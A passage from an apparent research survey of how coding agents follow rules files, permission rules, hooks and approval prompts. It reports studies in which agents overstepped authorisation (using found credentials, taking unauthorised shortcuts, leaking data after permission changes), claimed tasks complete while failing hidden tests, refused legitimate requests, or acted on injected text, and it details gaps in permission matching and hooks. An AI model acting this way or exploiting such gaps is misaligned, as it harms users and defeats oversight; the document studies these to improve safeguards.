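Dhuri found by accident that two rules clashed in the experiment described earlier, which put a gate in front of a mock web service. The 278-word rules file told agents to implement exactly what each task asked and nothing more, but it also said that any operation a caller might retry, such as a payment, must require an idempotency key. The caller sends this label with a request so that the server can recognise a repeat and avoid, for example, charging a customer twice.

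Most of the tasks did not mention idempotency keys, and Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenCode generally left them out. Codex CLI required them in 6 of 12 repositories, including one where the task was to issue access keys to users of a service. The tests that Dhuri hid from the agents never sent an idempotency key, so the server rejected their requests. Codex CLI averaged 99.0% without the file, 67.7% with it, and 100% with a file of similar length that contained no checkable rules.

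In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex CLI reported that the task was complete although its code had failed more than half of the hidden tests. The code had passed the tests Codex wrote, which were based on its own reading of the rules. A user who relied on the report would have had no sign that this reading differed from the one the hidden tests checked.

The file had a rule for ambiguous cases, which told the agent to choose the strictest reading consistent with the task and not to invent scope. The first instruction supports Codex CLI and the second supports the other three agents, so the rule did not resolve the conflict.

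Dhuri accepts that Codex CLI's reading was defensible. The hidden tests follow the other reading because Dhuri wrote them from the task descriptions without noticing the clash. The drop in the score therefore shows that four agents can read one sentence in two ways, and that software expecting one reading can break when an agent follows the other. It doesn't show that Codex CLI programmed worse with the file. How often such differences would occur again is unclear, since each combination ran once and the 11 misleading reports come from only four repositories.

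### Rules that have gone out of date

A rule can also conflict with the project itself when the project changes in a way the rule's author did not foresee. For example, a team may replace one way of logging messages with another and forget to update the line in CLAUDE.md that prescribes the old one.

In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the rules file asked for one convention and the existing code consistently used another. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature to every project. The agents' new code followed the rules file in 90.1% of 720 choices and the existing code in 4.2%.

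Claude Code reported the conflict to the user at the end of 79 of its 80 runs, but 86.2% of its choices in those 79 runs still followed the file. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 runs. It rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of them.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how the two sources reach the model. The harness presents the rules file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that text planted in a web page or file can't take control of the agent. The same training leads models to favour an outdated instruction over the code that contradicts it. Claude Code also introduces the rules file with an emphatic note that its instructions override default behaviour, but Codex CLI adds no such note and followed the file even more often.

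If this explanation is right, another instruction should change the outcome. In a sentence added to the user's personal rules file, Xu and Wu gave existing code precedence over documentation when the two disagree and asked the agent to report each conflict. The new code then followed the existing code in 91.4% of choices. Codex CLI stopped rewriting old code, and the tests passed in every run.

The added sentence probably has a drawback that the experiment did not measure. A team that has just adopted a new convention may also have a rules file that disagrees with most of its code, because the code has not been updated yet. The agent can't always tell this case from one where the file is wrong, so with the added sentence it would presumably keep writing code in the style that the team wants to abandon. Asking the agent to report conflicts at least gives someone a chance to notice.

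Outdated facts, such as a wrong path or command, cause a different problem. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) examined three real instructions that had become wrong when developers moved files. Across 732 runs, two models fixed small bugs with each instruction left as it was, corrected or removed.

The agents followed the outdated instruction and used the old path in 78 of 80 runs when the path was part of a test command, and in 55 of 80 when it was part of a procedure for adding a component. They never used it in the 84 runs where it only gave the location of some code, because those tasks did not require them to go there. The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whichever version of the instruction they had.

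The wrong test command weakened the agents' checks. It found no tests to run, but the agents often passed its output through another program, which made the call look successful. In 19 of Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs with that command, the first check of the fix ran no tests. The agents then usually found the right folder within a few calls.

None of them corrected the rules file, so the next session would start with the same mistake. Deleting the wrong test command did not reduce the number of tool calls Sonnet 5.5 needed, because it then had to work out how to run the tests.

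### Authority left implicit

People who ask an agent to find out why a program won't compile seldom add that it mustn't post their code on a public forum, because they expect it to understand that. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthorizationBench, a benchmark of 286 tasks expanded from 44 documented cases in which agents overstepped unstated limits like this one. Of these tasks, 32 concern software development.

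Each task consists of the user's instruction, a description of what counts as completing it, and a list of actions the user did not authorise. In the compiler example, the agent may read the forum but not post there from the user's account. The test environment doesn't block unauthorised actions, and the agent can always complete the task without them.

Four models each ran 286 tasks in three harnesses at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, harness and effort level. The rate was 19.1% among runs that completed the task, so completing a task does not indicate whether the agent stayed within its authority.

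This figure does not estimate how often coding agents overstep in daily use, because the tasks come from cases in which agents had already done so. Also, 118 of the 286 tasks include text planted by an attacker, so they test prompt injection rather than overreach. But in 87 matched pairs of tasks, the agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure, such as a vague request or an inconvenient permitted route (23.5% of runs), than when an attacker had planted instructions (17.6%).

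More reasoning barely changed the overall rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort, although it rose for some combinations and fell for others. Longer reasoning may not help an agent find a boundary that the instruction doesn't define.

Agents can ask the user what is allowed. They consulted the user before completing the task in 31.8% of runs, and overstepped in 14.0% of those and 21.6% of the rest. The difference persisted after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task, but they did not assign agents at random to ask or not to ask. Agents may ask more often when a boundary is easy to see, in which case they might have respected it without asking. The user was also simulated, and always replied and reliably refused anything unauthorised, whereas a busy person might approve a request without reading it.

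*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates on a harsher test, a set of 648 tasks that offer the agent a useful but unauthorised shortcut. For example, an agent drafting a follow-up email has the contact record it needs, but it could also search a manager's mailbox for more background. The models that completed at least 90% of the tasks took such shortcuts in 43% to 61% of runs. Weaker models took them less often, partly because they completed fewer tasks. The model with the lowest rate, 2.9%, completed 26.9% of the tasks.

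Cao and colleagues describe this as a stress test. Their automated check accepted a task only if trial models took a shortcut in at least two of eight attempts, so this selection partly explains the high rates. The shortcuts were mostly avoidable, however, since for 86% of the tasks at least one run completed the task without any unauthorised action.

Dhuri also used 20 small repositories to tempt coding agents to exceed their authority. In one group, the agent's own credential didn't work, but a file that the task did not require contained a more powerful one. In another, a service refused a request, but the documentation mentioned an older route marked "do not use". The third group contained a planted instruction, and the fourth contained a recommendation to install an invented software package.

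The gate checked requests against a fixed list of forbidden ones. The package group had no gate because installing a package did not involve the service. Agents behind the gate attempted something forbidden in 5 of 90 steps, and all 5 were by OpenCode with DeepSeek. Claude Code and Codex CLI made no such attempt in 60 steps. When the service refused a request in the second group, the agents behind the gate stopped and reported the refusal in all 30 runs.

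Because of the script error mentioned earlier, the runs with the rules file and those with no file took place only behind the gate. The ungated runs against the service all used the neutral file, so any difference between them and the other runs could come from either the missing gate or the different file. We can still compare blocked attempts, which occurred in 3 of 45 steps without the rules file and 2 of 45 with it, but these are far too few to show whether the file had any effect.

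Without the rules file, OpenCode used the more powerful credential in all five repositories where it could find one. The file for this group included a rule against using credentials that nobody had provided for the task. With that file, OpenCode tried to use such a credential once, but the gate blocked the request, so none reached the service. Five runs in each condition prove little, but the result is consistent with a written rule helping most when its author has foreseen the exact situation.

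The gate also depends on foresight. It blocked everything on its list because Dhuri had designed the boundaries and could write them all down. A route missing from the list would have stayed open.

### Permissions that change

Users also change their minds, and people join and leave teams. *CoSec* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that serve several groups of people and keep memories and files between conversations. In 96 of its 208 scenarios, the permissions change before the agent acts, for example because someone leaves a group or loses a role, or because two groups merge.

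Chen and colleagues classified 795 security failures after such changes. In 29.9% of them, the agent continued an earlier task or scheduled job as if nothing had changed. In 25.5%, it treated closer cooperation between groups as permission to share everything, and in 25.2%, it trusted restricted material because the source was familiar. In the other 19.4%, it kept using a withdrawn permission.

Changing permissions did not consistently make agents less reliable. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol disclosed protected information in 51.8% of the scenarios with fixed permissions and in 29.2% of those with changed permissions, while some other combinations of model and harness did worse after a change. Every scenario also contains an attack, such as a false claim of authority, so the failures show how agents mishandle changed permissions under pressure but don't measure how often they do so in ordinary work.

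The effect of a general instruction to respect group boundaries varied widely. With the model DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, the instruction reduced the disclosure rate from 82.7% to 58.7% in the OpenClaw harness but left it at 96.2% in the Hermes harness.

A coding agent might face the equivalent when a user allows it to deploy to a test server and later withdraws the permission. The message granting permission is still in the conversation, along with any plans the agent based on it.

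### Training, ambiguity and scoring

Yang and colleagues suspect that coding agents learn to finish tasks because developers never reward them for stopping. In training, an agent scores well for solving the problem and gets nothing for declining. The researchers did not test this idea, but another study shows that such rewards can have this effect.

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on tasks with explicit limits. In one task, the agent was allowed only a certain number of calls to an outside service, but further calls would still go through and produce more useful work. The reward measured only the work. Training made the model more productive but also more likely to break the limit. In one experiment, violations like this increased the reward in only a quarter of the training tasks, yet after 128 training updates the model broke the limit and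 earned more reward by doing so in 97.9% of runs on the outside-service task.

Shen then subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the model broke a limit. Suppose the best possible reward is V₁ for a run that breaks the limit and V₀ for a run that respects it. A penalty λ makes respecting the limit the better strategy only if

λ > V₁ − V₀.

The model trained with the penalty completed 89.1% of 32 unfamiliar tasks without a violation, compared with 53.1% for the model trained on the work alone. Both models did all the required work. When Shen applied the penalty to a model that had already learned to break limits, it reduced the violations but did not eliminate them.

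This is good evidence that rewarding results alone can teach a model to ignore limits it has read. It doesn't show that this happened to any commercial coding agent, because the model was small and Shen built the tasks so that breaking the limits earned reward.

Other results don't fit a general drive to finish tasks. In DeputyBench, GPT-6.2 Astra refused or deferred 31.8% of legitimate requests, and GPT-6.2 Sol 45.2%. In AuthorizationBench, the combinations of model and harness that completed more tasks did not overstep more often. The training explanation is most convincing for the quoted bans, where the rule was clear and the agent could obey it only by leaving the task undone.

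Ambiguity explains other failures better. The agents in DeputyBench succeeded almost every time once they knew what to check, and those in AuthorizationBench overstepped less often when they had consulted the user. Both sets of agents seem to have lacked information rather than willingness to comply. But ambiguity can't explain why an agent contributed to a project after reading that it banned AI contributions, unless the agent was unsure whose wishes counted.

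Some apparent failures may be disagreements with the person who wrote the test. In one AuthorizationBench task, a user asked an AI agent to send the dates of some performances to a booking agent, and the AI also sent the venue, the city and a short memo. The judging model accepted this, but a human reviewer thought it went beyond the request. The two agreed on 97 of 100 sampled runs, but they were checking for actions that Zhang and colleagues had already listed as unauthorised, so their agreement doesn't show that most users would consider the same actions unauthorised.

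Cao and colleagues rely partly on unwritten professional norms, about which people may disagree. Some assistants, for example, might think it normal to search past correspondence before drafting an email. Cao and colleagues also reviewed 20 of their own tasks by hand and judged the success criteria valid in only 70% of them. RepoComplianceBench counts finished changes and a completed pull request description as a submission, although the user could still read the project's policy and decide not to send them.

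These choices affect the headline rates more than the comparisons within a study. Even if Xu and Wu were wrong to treat the file as outdated, one sentence still reversed what the agents did. The drop in Codex CLI's score is an exception. Dhuri's rules file added a requirement for an idempotency key, which the hidden tests did not send. If they had sent one, Codex CLI might have kept its score, and the other three agents might have appeared to ignore a rule.

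## Allow, ask and deny rules, and which rules software can enforce

Unlike a line in a rules file, a permission rule doesn't depend on the model following it. But someone has to write the rule as a pattern that software can match, which isn't possible for some of the rules developers care about most.

### How Claude Code matches a tool call

A permission rule in Claude Code names a tool and usually adds a pattern in parentheses. For example, `Bash(git push *)` covers shell commands that begin with "git push", and the asterisk stands for any text. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. A more specific rule gets no priority, so an allow rule can't make an exception to a deny rule.

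Suppose a developer denies `rm *` (which deletes files), sets `git push *` to ask and allows `git *`. In Manual mode, where Claude Code asks the user about most actions that no rule covers, five commands would have these results:

| Command | Matching rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `git commit -m "Fix typo"` | Allow | Runs |
| `git push` | Ask and allow | Claude Code asks |
| `git commit -m "Fix typo" && rm notes.txt` | Allow for the first part, deny for the second | Blocked |
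| `ls` | None | Runs, because Claude Code has a built-in list of read-only commands |
| `npm install` | None | Claude Code asks |

The third command joins two commands in one line. Claude Code splits such lines and checks each part. The line runs without a prompt only if every part is allowed, but a single denied part blocks all of it. File rules work similarly for symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. An allow rule applies only if it matches both the link and its target, while a deny rule applies if it matches either.

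Whether `npm install` runs depends on the permission mode. Claude Code sends the command to the automated reviewer in auto mode, runs it in bypass mode, and blocks it in dontAsk mode, which never prompts the user.

### How Codex differs

In Codex, a rule pairs the first words of a command with a decision, which can be allow, prompt or forbidden. If several rules match, Codex applies the most restrictive, according to OpenAI's *Rules*. This resembles Claude Code's order, but "allow" means something different in Codex, where it lets the command run outside the sandbox without a prompt.

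In Codex, a command that matches no rule normally runs inside the sandbox. By default, it can write only to the project and temporary folders and has no network access, and Codex asks before going beyond those limits, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Because the sandbox limits the damage, Codex can run an unfamiliar command without a prompt, whereas Claude Code in Manual mode asks first. Within OpenAI, the rules let common harmless commands run outside the sandbox and block or require approval for specific dangerous ones, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*.

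Codex also has permission profiles, a beta feature that controls access to files and websites. When two file entries in a profile conflict, the more specific one applies. OpenAI's *Permissions* gives an example profile that blocks a user's Documents folder but allows writing to one folder inside it. Equivalent rules in Claude Code would block the inner folder too, so a team that uses both agents can't copy its file rules from one to the other unchanged.

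### User, project and administrator settings

According to Anthropic, Claude Code reads settings from four files, and an organisation can deliver more settings from a web console. A deny rule from any of these sources overrides an allow rule from any other. Developers can therefore be stricter than their team but not more permissive, and nobody can override a rule in the administrator's managed settings. Administrators can also make Claude Code ignore every permission rule except their own.

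A project's shared settings pose a risk because anyone who downloads the project also downloads its rules. Claude Code ignores the project's allow rules until the user accepts a dialog that lists what those rules permit. Deny and ask rules apply immediately because they can only restrict the agent.

Users can install extensions called mods, which can approve a call that a deny rule or a hook would block. By default, mods cannot do this on machines with managed settings or in sessions logged in through a Team or Enterprise account.

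Codex administrators can write rules that prompt or forbid, but not rules that allow. Codex merges these with the user's rules and applies the strictest. Organisations can deliver the administrators' rules from OpenAI's servers, but OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes that delivery as best-effort. If Codex has no valid saved copy and can't fetch a new one, it continues without the administrators' rules. Administrators who can't accept this can install the rules as a file on each machine.

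### Hooks

Hooks can do more than match a pattern. In Claude Code, a hook can block a call, force an approval prompt or skip the prompt. If a hook blocks a call, allow rules can't override it, but deny and ask rules still apply to calls a hook approves. Codex hooks can also block a call, and in both harnesses a hook can rewrite a call before it runs.

The harnesses differ in how they handle hook output they don't support. According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, if a hook requests an approval prompt before a tool call, Codex records an error and proceeds with the call. A hook that forces a prompt in Claude Code would therefore offer no protection if a developer copied it unchanged to Codex. Mistral's coding agent, Vibe, runs hooks before its permission prompt. According to Mistral's documentation, a hook's decision defaults to "allow" and Vibe ignores fields it doesn't recognise. If a developer misspelled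 "decision", the hook's refusal would presumably have no effect.

Codex also skips any new or changed hook until the user has reviewed it, unless an administrator manages the hook. This prevents a downloaded project from quietly running its own program. But if the changed hook was a safety check, the check is off until someone reviews it.

### A command's text and its effect

As the branch-deletion example showed, a pattern matches a command's text, not the effect the user cares about. A deny rule can therefore miss a differently worded command with the same effect, and an allow rule can permit more than its author meant. For example, `git push` may update the main branch or another one, depending on the project's settings. An allow rule for the project's test command permits whatever the tests contain when the command runs, including code the agent has just written.

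Mismatches can also block harmless commands. Anthropic describes a rule meant to allow downloads from GitHub with the program curl, which doesn't match a command that puts an option before the address.

Adding more patterns helps with common cases but can't solve the problem completely. Rice's theorem implies that no general procedure can tell from a program's code whether running it will ever delete a file. Software can recognise many simple commands and refuse those it can't analyse. If it lets those run, it has to control their operations as they happen, as a sandbox does.

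### Reference monitors and safe defaults

James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force, set out the requirements for a dependable check on programs. It described a reference monitor, a component that checks a program's attempts to use files and other resources. The monitor must be tamper-proof, run on every attempt, and be small enough to analyse and test thoroughly.

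Harnesses partly meet the first requirement. The default Codex sandbox makes the project's `.codex` folder read-only, so commands inside the sandbox can't rewrite the project's rules. Claude Code also protects its own settings folder, but in bypass mode it no longer prompts before writing there.

The second requirement is what Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder called complete mediation in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Neither harness fully meets it. Claude Code applies a deny rule for a file to its own file tools and to the shell commands it recognises, but not to a program that opens the file directly. OpenAI calls the Codex hook that runs before tool calls a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary, partly because the agent can often do equivalent work through another tool. In April 2026, Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* warned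 that Codex could read almost anything on a computer however Codex was configured, although this is a customer's report and not the vendor's.

Claude Code's rule-matching code is difficult to analyze thoroughly because it has to interpret shell syntax, nested commands, links and several kinds of path. According to Anthropic's documentation, earlier versions failed to apply some deny rules to certain files, but Anthropic has since fixed this. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex hooks did not yet intercept all shell calls as of May 2026.

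Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended fail-safe defaults, where the system refuses access unless a rule permits it. They argued that a mistake in a rule granting access usually makes the system refuse something legitimate, and a user soon complains. A mistake in a rule excluding access lets through something that should have been refused, and quite possibly nobody notices.

A deny rule in Claude Code can protect the wrong folder without the developer noticing. If a developer puts `Read(/secrets/**)` in their personal settings to protect a project's secrets folder, the leading slash refers to Claude Code's own settings folder instead of the project. The developer may not notice the mistake until the agent reads a secret. Codex helps developers catch some mistakes in its command rules by letting them list examples that a rule should and shouldn't match, which it checks when it loads the rule.

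By the same principle, Manual mode has a fail-safe default, but Codex's handling of missing administrator requirements does not. Anthropic suggests a configuration that allows all shell commands and uses a hook to reject a few. This is convenient, but it permits every dangerous command that the hook's author didn't think of.

### The rules people write

The default protects users only if their allow rules are narrow, and many are not. Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. It added that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have a rule for an interpreter such as Python or Node. Interpreters run any program they are given, so Anthropic considers these rules essentially the same as allowing everything.

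Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, about 97% of rule writers had a rule broad enough to permit almost anything. If they are shares of rule writers, 48% of rule writers had such a rule, or about 24% of all active users. Either way, a large minority of users had removed most of the protection that prompts could give them.

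As mentioned earlier, 25% of interactive sessions start with prompts bypassed. In addition, 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

Anthropic published these figures when it made its automated reviewer the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual permissions work badly. The figures also don't distinguish careless configurations from reasonable ones. Anthropic recommends bypass mode only in isolated environments such as containers, but it didn't report how many of the bypassed sessions ran in one.

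Public repositories show little of how developers set permission rules. Galster and colleagues found a settings file in only 203 of 1,297 repositories that configure Claude Code. When a user clicks "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code saves the rule in a local settings file that normally stays out of version control, so colleagues reviewing the project are unlikely to see it.

### What a monitor can enforce

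Even a perfect reference monitor couldn't enforce every rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider considered monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when the next step would break a rule. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties.

A safety property forbids something bad that happens at a definite point and that nothing later can repair. Let σ be a complete run of a program and σ[..i] its first i steps. A rule P is a safety property if, for every run σ that breaks P,

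there is some i such that every run beginning with σ[..i] also breaks P.

This is because the monitor can check only the steps taken so far. If a run can break the rule without ever reaching a point where the violation is certain, the monitor must either let it continue or halt other runs that would have followed the rule.

This excludes two important groups of rules. The first is liveness properties, which require something good to happen eventually, as in "answer every bug report". A monitor can never halt a run for violating one, because an unfinished run could still comply later. The second is rules about the flow of information. A program leaks a password if its output depends on the password, but a monitor observes only one run, and detecting the leak may require comparing runs with different passwords.

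Being a safety property isn't enough, however. The monitor must also be able to see the forbidden step and prevent it, as Dhuri's gate could for the requests on its list. Five typical rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Type | What a check can do |
|---|---|---|
| "Use pnpm, not npm" | Safety | Block ordinary uses by matching the command |
| "Never push to main" | Safety | Enforce it where the check can see which branch will change |
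| "Run the tests before finishing" | Safety, if it means "don't finish untested" | Enforce it when the agent tries to finish |
| "Never reveal the API key" | Information flow | Enforce only a stricter substitute |
| "Keep changes minimal" | Judgement about the task | Enforce only a rough substitute |

A pattern is a poor check for the second rule because a push command may not name a branch. A hook could use Git to find which branch the push would update. Checking on the server that holds the main branch is better, because the server receives the actual change.

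A monitor that can only halt an agent can't enforce the rule about tests, because stopping an agent that is about to finish without running them still leaves them unrun. Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker proved in *Edit Automata* (2005) that monitors able to insert or suppress actions can enforce some rules that halting alone can't. An earlier edition of OpenAI's *Hooks* describes a Codex hook that runs when the agent tries to end its turn and can send it back to work with a reason, such as failing tests. The hook could also run the tests itself instead of relying on the agent. In either case, it should confirm that some tests ran, since the outdated command that Mehtiyev and colleagues studied found none and often still appeared to succeed.

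A monitor could protect the API key by forbidding all network access once the agent has read the file that contains it. One of Schneider's examples of a safety property is almost the same rule. The rule prevents leaks over the network, but it also blocks every later legitimate connection, including pushing finished work.

"Keep changes minimal" is hard to enforce mainly because software would have to know what smaller change would have done the job. A check could stop the agent after 200 changed lines, and Schneider's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the limit is a safety property. But the check would block a large change that the task needs and accept a small one that the task doesn't need.

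### Turning a rules file into checks

Writing a check for every line of a rules file takes work, and few projects do it. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, describes a system that uses language models to write the checks. It first splits the rules file at its headings and keeps the headings with each rule, so that "use pytest" in a section on the backend doesn't apply to the whole project. A model rewrites each rule as a self-contained sentence, and the system then sorts the rules into four groups:

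| Group | Example | How ContextCov checks it | Checks in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | "Use pnpm, not npm" | A program inspects the command before it runs | 296 |
| Source code | "Prefer `async/await`" over an older style | A program searches the structure of the code | 241 |
| Module structure | "The UI layer must not import from the database layer" | A program searches a graph of which modules use which | 158 |
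| Design intent | Don't use another component's storage keys | A model reviews the change and can only warn | 93 |

For the first three groups, Claude Code writes each check as a short Python program, which developers can read and edit. ContextCov interprets ambiguous rules strictly. For example, it takes "use pnpm" to forbid three other package managers throughout the project, even if the rule's author meant it for only one folder. Sharma argues that this is safer because developers can correct a false alarm, while missed violations accumulate.

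Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 real bug reports from 12 Python projects. The reports were older than today's coding agents, so a model wrote a new AGENTS.md for each project from its contributor guides, formatter settings and automated workflows. OpenCode with GPT-5.2 then attempted every bug in three conditions. The final code had no violations in 88.3% of cases when the agent received feedback from ContextCov's checks, 67.0% when it had only the rules file, and 50.3% when it received feedback from a second model. All the remaining violations with ContextCov were in the source-code group.

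ContextCov's own checks decided what counted as a violation, which makes the 88.3% less impressive. The agent using ContextCov got up to five rounds of feedback from these checks before they scored it, while the agent with only the rules file got none. The result is good evidence that an agent can fix a violation when a program points to it, but weaker evidence that the agent did what the rules meant. When people reviewed 384 violations that the checks had reported in the projects' existing code, they agreed with 82.8%, so about one report in six was wrong. This review couldn't reveal violations that the checks had missed.

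The 50.3% may also be an error, because Sharma reports identical results for those runs on two different measures. By both the executable checks and the second model's verdict, 151 of 300 runs were clean and the average was 1.01 violations.

Overall, the agent fixed 172 bugs with ContextCov enforcing the rules and 159 with only the rules file. The difference is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.031), but not after a standard correction for the study's three comparisons. In pylint, the project with the most checks, the agent fixed three of six bugs without ContextCov and none with it, but six bugs are too few to show that the checks caused the drop. The average run took 422 seconds with ContextCov and 328 without it.

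ContextCov does not enforce rules that are too vague to specify, and it can only warn about rules on design intent. Design-intent checks made up only 93 of the 788, but the test files probably understate how common hard-to-enforce rules are. The model that wrote those files drew partly on formatter settings and automated workflows, which cover things software already checks. A team's own file is likely to contain more rules like "keep changes minimal".

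## Approval prompts and the people who answer them

Software can't determine whether a change is larger than the task needs, or whether a user who wrote "old branches" meant only the local ones. The user often can, so many harnesses prompt the user for approval. Wang, Li and Tian examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 prompted users to approve individual actions while the agent worked (*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, 2026). How much protection these prompts provide depends on what information they contain and whether users still read them after seeing dozens.

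### What a prompt shows

Anthropic's documentation shows a typical Claude Code prompt, with a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command (`npm test`) and four possible answers. The user can say yes, say yes and stop further prompts for commands of this form, say yes and hand later decisions to the automated reviewer, or say no.

A user answering an approval prompt has to work out what the command will do in this project, whether the task needs it and whether anyone could undo it. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files, most of them coding agents. User approval played a part in 105. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making its effects clear (some reports had both problems). These counts can't show how often prompts fail,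 because people don't file reports about prompts that worked.

Sometimes the information missing from an approval prompt is in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who lets an agent send an auditor "summary totals only". Text planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved of the recipient and the file name looks harmless, but nothing in the request shows that the file contains the invoice details the user wanted to withhold.

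Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer judged 12 requests from agents doing office work, and six of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
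| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Giving volunteers more information clearly helped. It is less certain that rearranging the facts helped, because the estimated benefit was 7.9 percentage points with a 95% interval that includes zero. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, rearranging the facts made no difference, and volunteers approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with either arrangement.

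Better prompts also took about twice as long to answer. At these speeds, 100 prompts would take 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the most effective version. Anthropic writes that developers can face dozens or hundreds of security decisions from prompts every day, and few would spend an hour on them.

### How one answer becomes a rule

The second answer in the Claude Code prompt reads "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". Choosing it saves an allow rule that covers every later command beginning with `npm test`, including in future sessions in the same repository. If the line joins several commands, this answer can save up to five rules at once. Approval to edit files lasts only until the session ends. According to Anthropic, Claude Code offers a lasting approval only when the prompt can show everything the approval would allow.

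GitHub's coding agent, Copilot CLI, lets users approve a tool for the rest of a session. In an example from GitHub's documentation, the agent asks to delete one file, and the user approves the deletion tool for the session. The agent can then run any deletion command without asking, including one that removes everything in the folder. Copilot CLI can also save approvals permanently. According to GitHub, a saved approval for a tool applies to one repository, but a saved approval for a web domain applies to all of the user's sessions.

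Codex writes a lasting approval to the user's personal rules file, so it isn't tied to one project. Codex may also suggest the rule, and OpenAI tells users to check the suggested wording carefully before accepting it. Accepting a rule carelessly can be risky, because an allow rule in Codex lets the command run outside the sandbox.

When a user's approval of one command also covers later ones, the user is approving commands they haven't seen. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems for agents and found that only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Two others adjusted their rules based on the user's answers and offered no way to prevent or reverse the changes. Michael and Roesner object that such systems treat a single decision as valid in all future circumstances.

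Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, add that even a repeated answer to an approval prompt may not reflect the user's preference. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Some interviewees clicked through familiar prompts or skipped the review when a deadline was close. A harness that learned from those clicks would treat approvals given out of tiredness as the user's preferences.

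A refusal, by contrast, often covers less than the user intends. After one interviewee refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. It may well have respected them, since agents commonly look for a permitted alternative. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Claude Code users can attach a comment to a refusal, such as "don't delete anything on the server", but the harness only passes it to the model as text and doesn't enforce it.

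### An experiment with one dangerous command

Anthropic measured how often people catch a dangerous command by planting one in the sessions of 1,053 paid testers. The testers, hired through a research vendor, knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

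Anthropic reported in August 2026 that the testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The reviewer blocked 800 that the tester had approved, and testers refused 6 that the reviewer allowed. The other numbers in this table follow by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
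| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding human approval to the software reviewer would have made little difference, because the testers rarely refused the dangerous commands that the reviewer missed. They refused 5.2% of those, compared with 14.6% of the commands the reviewer blocked. Requiring approval from both for every command would have stopped 943 commands, up from 937 with the reviewer alone, which raises the share from 89.0% to 89.6%.

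Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one such command, so this compares different people, not the same person over time. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose the moment for the swap. If testers who clicked through prompts quickly also reached higher prompt counts, that would explain part of the decline.

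The test conditions differed from ordinary work in ways that could have skewed the result in either direction. The testers were probably less careful because the projects weren't theirs and they had no files or customers of their own to lose. But they also knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. Because each tester saw only one staged command, the study can't distinguish people who never read prompts from people who read some of them. It also gives no false-alarm rate for either side, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053.

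Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, as it did in its figures on allow rules, but the gap is very large. Even developers who were four times as attentive in their own projects would catch only 54% of such commands.

### Habituation

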